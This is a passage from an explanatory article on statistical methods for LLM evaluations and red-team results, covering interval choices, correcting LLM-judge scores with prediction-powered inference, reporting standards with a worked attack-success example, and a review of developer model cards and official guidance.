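Not every study needs a hierarchical model. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduced evalstats, a Python package that chooses a method based on the type of data and the sample size. Arawjo based these choices on simulations, mostly with 15 to 100 items.

The simulations for a single success rate used true rates from 2% to 98%. The Wilson interval contained the true rate 95.3% of the time and the Bayesian Jeffreys interval 95.6%, and their average widths were nearly the same. The ordinary bootstrap interval contained it only 82.5% of the time. Arawjo chose Wilson because the package's other methods are mostly frequentist, so the choice is not evidence against the Jeffreys interval.

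When two systems answer the same pass-or-fail items, evalstats uses the Bonett-Price interval, an adjusted version of the Wald interval for paired data. Here it is beside the Bayesian paired method that Bowyer and colleagues proposed:

| Simulated paired data | Bonett-Price | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Lowest coverage in any setting | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Real differences detected | 20% | 24% |
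| Time per interval | 0.07 ms | 5.3 ms |

Bonett-Price and the Bayesian method are both reasonable choices. Bonett-Price is faster and has a better worst case, while the Bayesian method detects slightly more real differences. On resampled benchmark results, the two scored almost identically on a measure that combines interval width and coverage.

The simulations did not include attack families or other clusters, so they do not support using the package's default intervals on the worked dataset.

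### Correcting a judge with evalstats

Arawjo warns most strongly against running statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. In one simulated setting with pass-or-fail scores, agreement was high (a kappa of 0.81), yet uncorrected tests found false differences about 37% of the time. On 1-to-5 ratings, the risk was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the judge's scores have little random noise.

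An example with real data used 860 student essays on four topics. Scores from a panel of six judge models agreed fairly well with those from human raters (a kappa of 0.66) and differed significantly between topics ($p=0.0002$), but the human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference ($p=0.47$).

Arawjo corrects such errors with prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, this method takes the judge's average over all $N$ responses and adds the average difference between human and judge on the $n$ responses that people also scored:

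$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{labelled}}(H_i-J_i)$$

In the earlier hand-scoring example, the judge flagged 20% of 120 attempts. Among the 60 that people also scored, the judge flagged 12 and people found 8 successes. The corrected rate is $20\%+(8-12)/60$, or 13.3%, the same as before. evalstats also adjusts the weight on the judge's scores, so a poor judge has little influence.

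If $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and human scores, the combined data are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}$$

human scores. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so the 60 hand scores become worth about 77. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and dropping it below 0.2. With 30 human scores, 300 judge scores and a $\rho^2$ of 0.4, the gain is about 17 human scores, which may not justify building a judge at all.

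The corrected test found no significant difference on the student essays ($p=0.31$). When Arawjo redrew the 30 labelled essays per topic 300 times, the test found a significant difference in 5% of draws, as expected of a test at the 5% level.

The correction works only if the team labels a random sample of responses and does not tune the judge on them. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human scores per condition, and the evalstats package requires at least 15. The worked example has ten hand scores per family, too few for evalstats to correct each family separately. The team can still try the hierarchical model for hand-scored subsets.

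### Why not Bayesian?

Arawjo sees a Bayesian version of evalstats as an exciting direction but gives four reasons for not building one now: users find priors hard to choose, many Bayesian methods need heavy computation, some of the intervals were too wide in the simulations, and many readers expect frequentist results.

The difficulty of choosing priors is the most serious reason for red teams to avoid hierarchical models. With six families, switching between two priors that both seemed defensible changed the estimate for family F from 36% to 46%. But with so few families, the other methods also depend on assumptions. The t-interval assumes that the average of the six family rates behaves roughly as it would if the rates were normally distributed, and the simple Wilson interval assumes that families don't matter. Readers can at least see a prior in the report and object to it.

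Computing time hardly matters for one study of 120 attempts, although it does matter for a package that must return results instantly or for simulations with millions of fits.

The evidence on interval width is mixed. The Bayesian paired interval was too conservative, but Bonett-Price was slightly more so. evalstats uses a Bayesian interval for paired 1-to-5 ratings because it was narrower than the alternatives and still had good coverage.

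It is reasonable to include a familiar interval beside the Bayesian one because readers expect it. Arawjo also acknowledges that people often misread confidence intervals as credible intervals.

Bayesian methods have the clearest advantage when data are sparse and have several overlapping groups. Hardy and colleagues chose Bayesian methods because variance estimates can become unstable in such data, especially when success rates are near 0% or 100%. They also warn that priors cannot replace missing evidence. If two sets of models share no tasks or scaffolds, a hierarchical model will still produce a comparison, but one that comes from its assumptions.

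The choice of method therefore depends mostly on the data and the question:

| Data and question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| One rate from independent prompts | Wilson or Beta interval |
| Two targets, same independent prompts | Bonett-Price interval or Bayesian paired model |
| Average over many families of similar size | Clustered standard error |
| Average over a handful of families | t-interval on the family rates, or a hierarchical model |
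| A rate for each family, some with few attempts | Hierarchical model |
| An average scored by a judge, with at least 30 random human scores | Prediction-powered inference |
| Judge errors that differ between families, with few human scores in each | Hierarchical model that includes the judge |
| Several targets, prompts and raters, with gaps in the data | Hierarchical model |

Only the hierarchical models need priors on the spread between groups. They also need the most checking because their extra precision comes from extra assumptions, as Keller and colleagues note for their own mixed models.

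### What to report

Readers need enough detail to recalculate the main result and to see which assumptions it depends on. A report should contain:

- The estimand, including the kinds of attack, target and rater that the claim covers. Chouldechova and colleagues add that the team should check its harmful requests, since complying with a harmless one is no failure of safety.
- The number of attempts and successes in each family, as whole numbers.
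- The number of attempts per goal and per prompt, and the rule for stopping.
- Who scored the responses and how accurately. For a judge, this means the exact model and instructions, its error rates, and how the team chose the responses for human scoring.
- The formula of the statistical model and all its priors.
- An interval for every estimate, with a note on whether it allows for new prompts, new families or new raters.
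- For comparisons, the size of the difference and the probability that one system is safer than the other.
- The main results under at least one other reasonable prior.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, also includes the reasons for the sample size and a record of which analyses the team planned in advance. Kaur's template for results with no successes has a field for the intraclass correlation or an upper limit on it.

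To see the difference this makes, suppose a developer patches the model in the worked dataset and the team sends the same 120 prompts to the new version. A short report might read:

> The patch lowered the attack success rate from 20% to 12%.

A full report on the same invented data could read:

> We estimated how much the patch lowers the success rate of new prompts, averaged over attack families like the six we tested. We wrote 20 prompts for each family and sent each prompt once to the unpatched version and once to the patched version. An attempt succeeded if the response gave usable help with the harmful request. Two raters, who did not know which version had written a response, scored all 240 responses. They agreed on 226, and a third rater decided the other 14. The table below shows the results. The average success rate was 20% before the patch (95% interval 1% to 39%) and 12% after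 it (1% to 23%). To compare the versions, we modelled the six differences in success rate as draws from a normal distribution, with flat priors on its mean and on the logarithm of its standard deviation. The estimated reduction is 8 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from an increase of 1 point to a reduction of 18. The probability that the patch lowers the average success rate is 97%. With a sceptical prior on the mean (normal, centred on no change, standard deviation 5 points), the estimated reduction is 5 points and the probability is 92%. We chose the six families by hand, so the intervals assume that other families resemble them. They do not account for raters who would apply a different standard.
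>
> | Successes out of 20 | A | B | C | D | E | F | All |
> |---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
> | Before the patch | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
> | After the patch | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

The short version is accurate about the prompts tested, but it leaves out that the average effect on other families could be close to zero and that half of the improvement came from family F, which still succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts. The paired comparison shows that the patch probably helped, even though the two intervals for the average rates overlap almost completely.

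### What developers and official guidance do in 2026

Published reports usually contain much less. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers found only one result with exact counts of both harmful cases and total cases. None of the documents described how strongly results depended on one another.

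In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But the model had answered each prompt five times, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate how often a response was harmful. That rate is closer to what a user would experience.

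Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 is better in this respect, since its prompt-injection results cover both attempts and scenarios.

Official guidance has focused on ordinary benchmarks. NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft about automated tests of language models. According to Arawjo, NIST proposes that evaluators quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes that they reduce the errors of language model judges. Arawjo complains that such guidance often does not recommend particular methods.

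*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. It explicitly excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results, so a red team that follows it still has to decide how to handle attack families, repeated attempts and raters who disagree.
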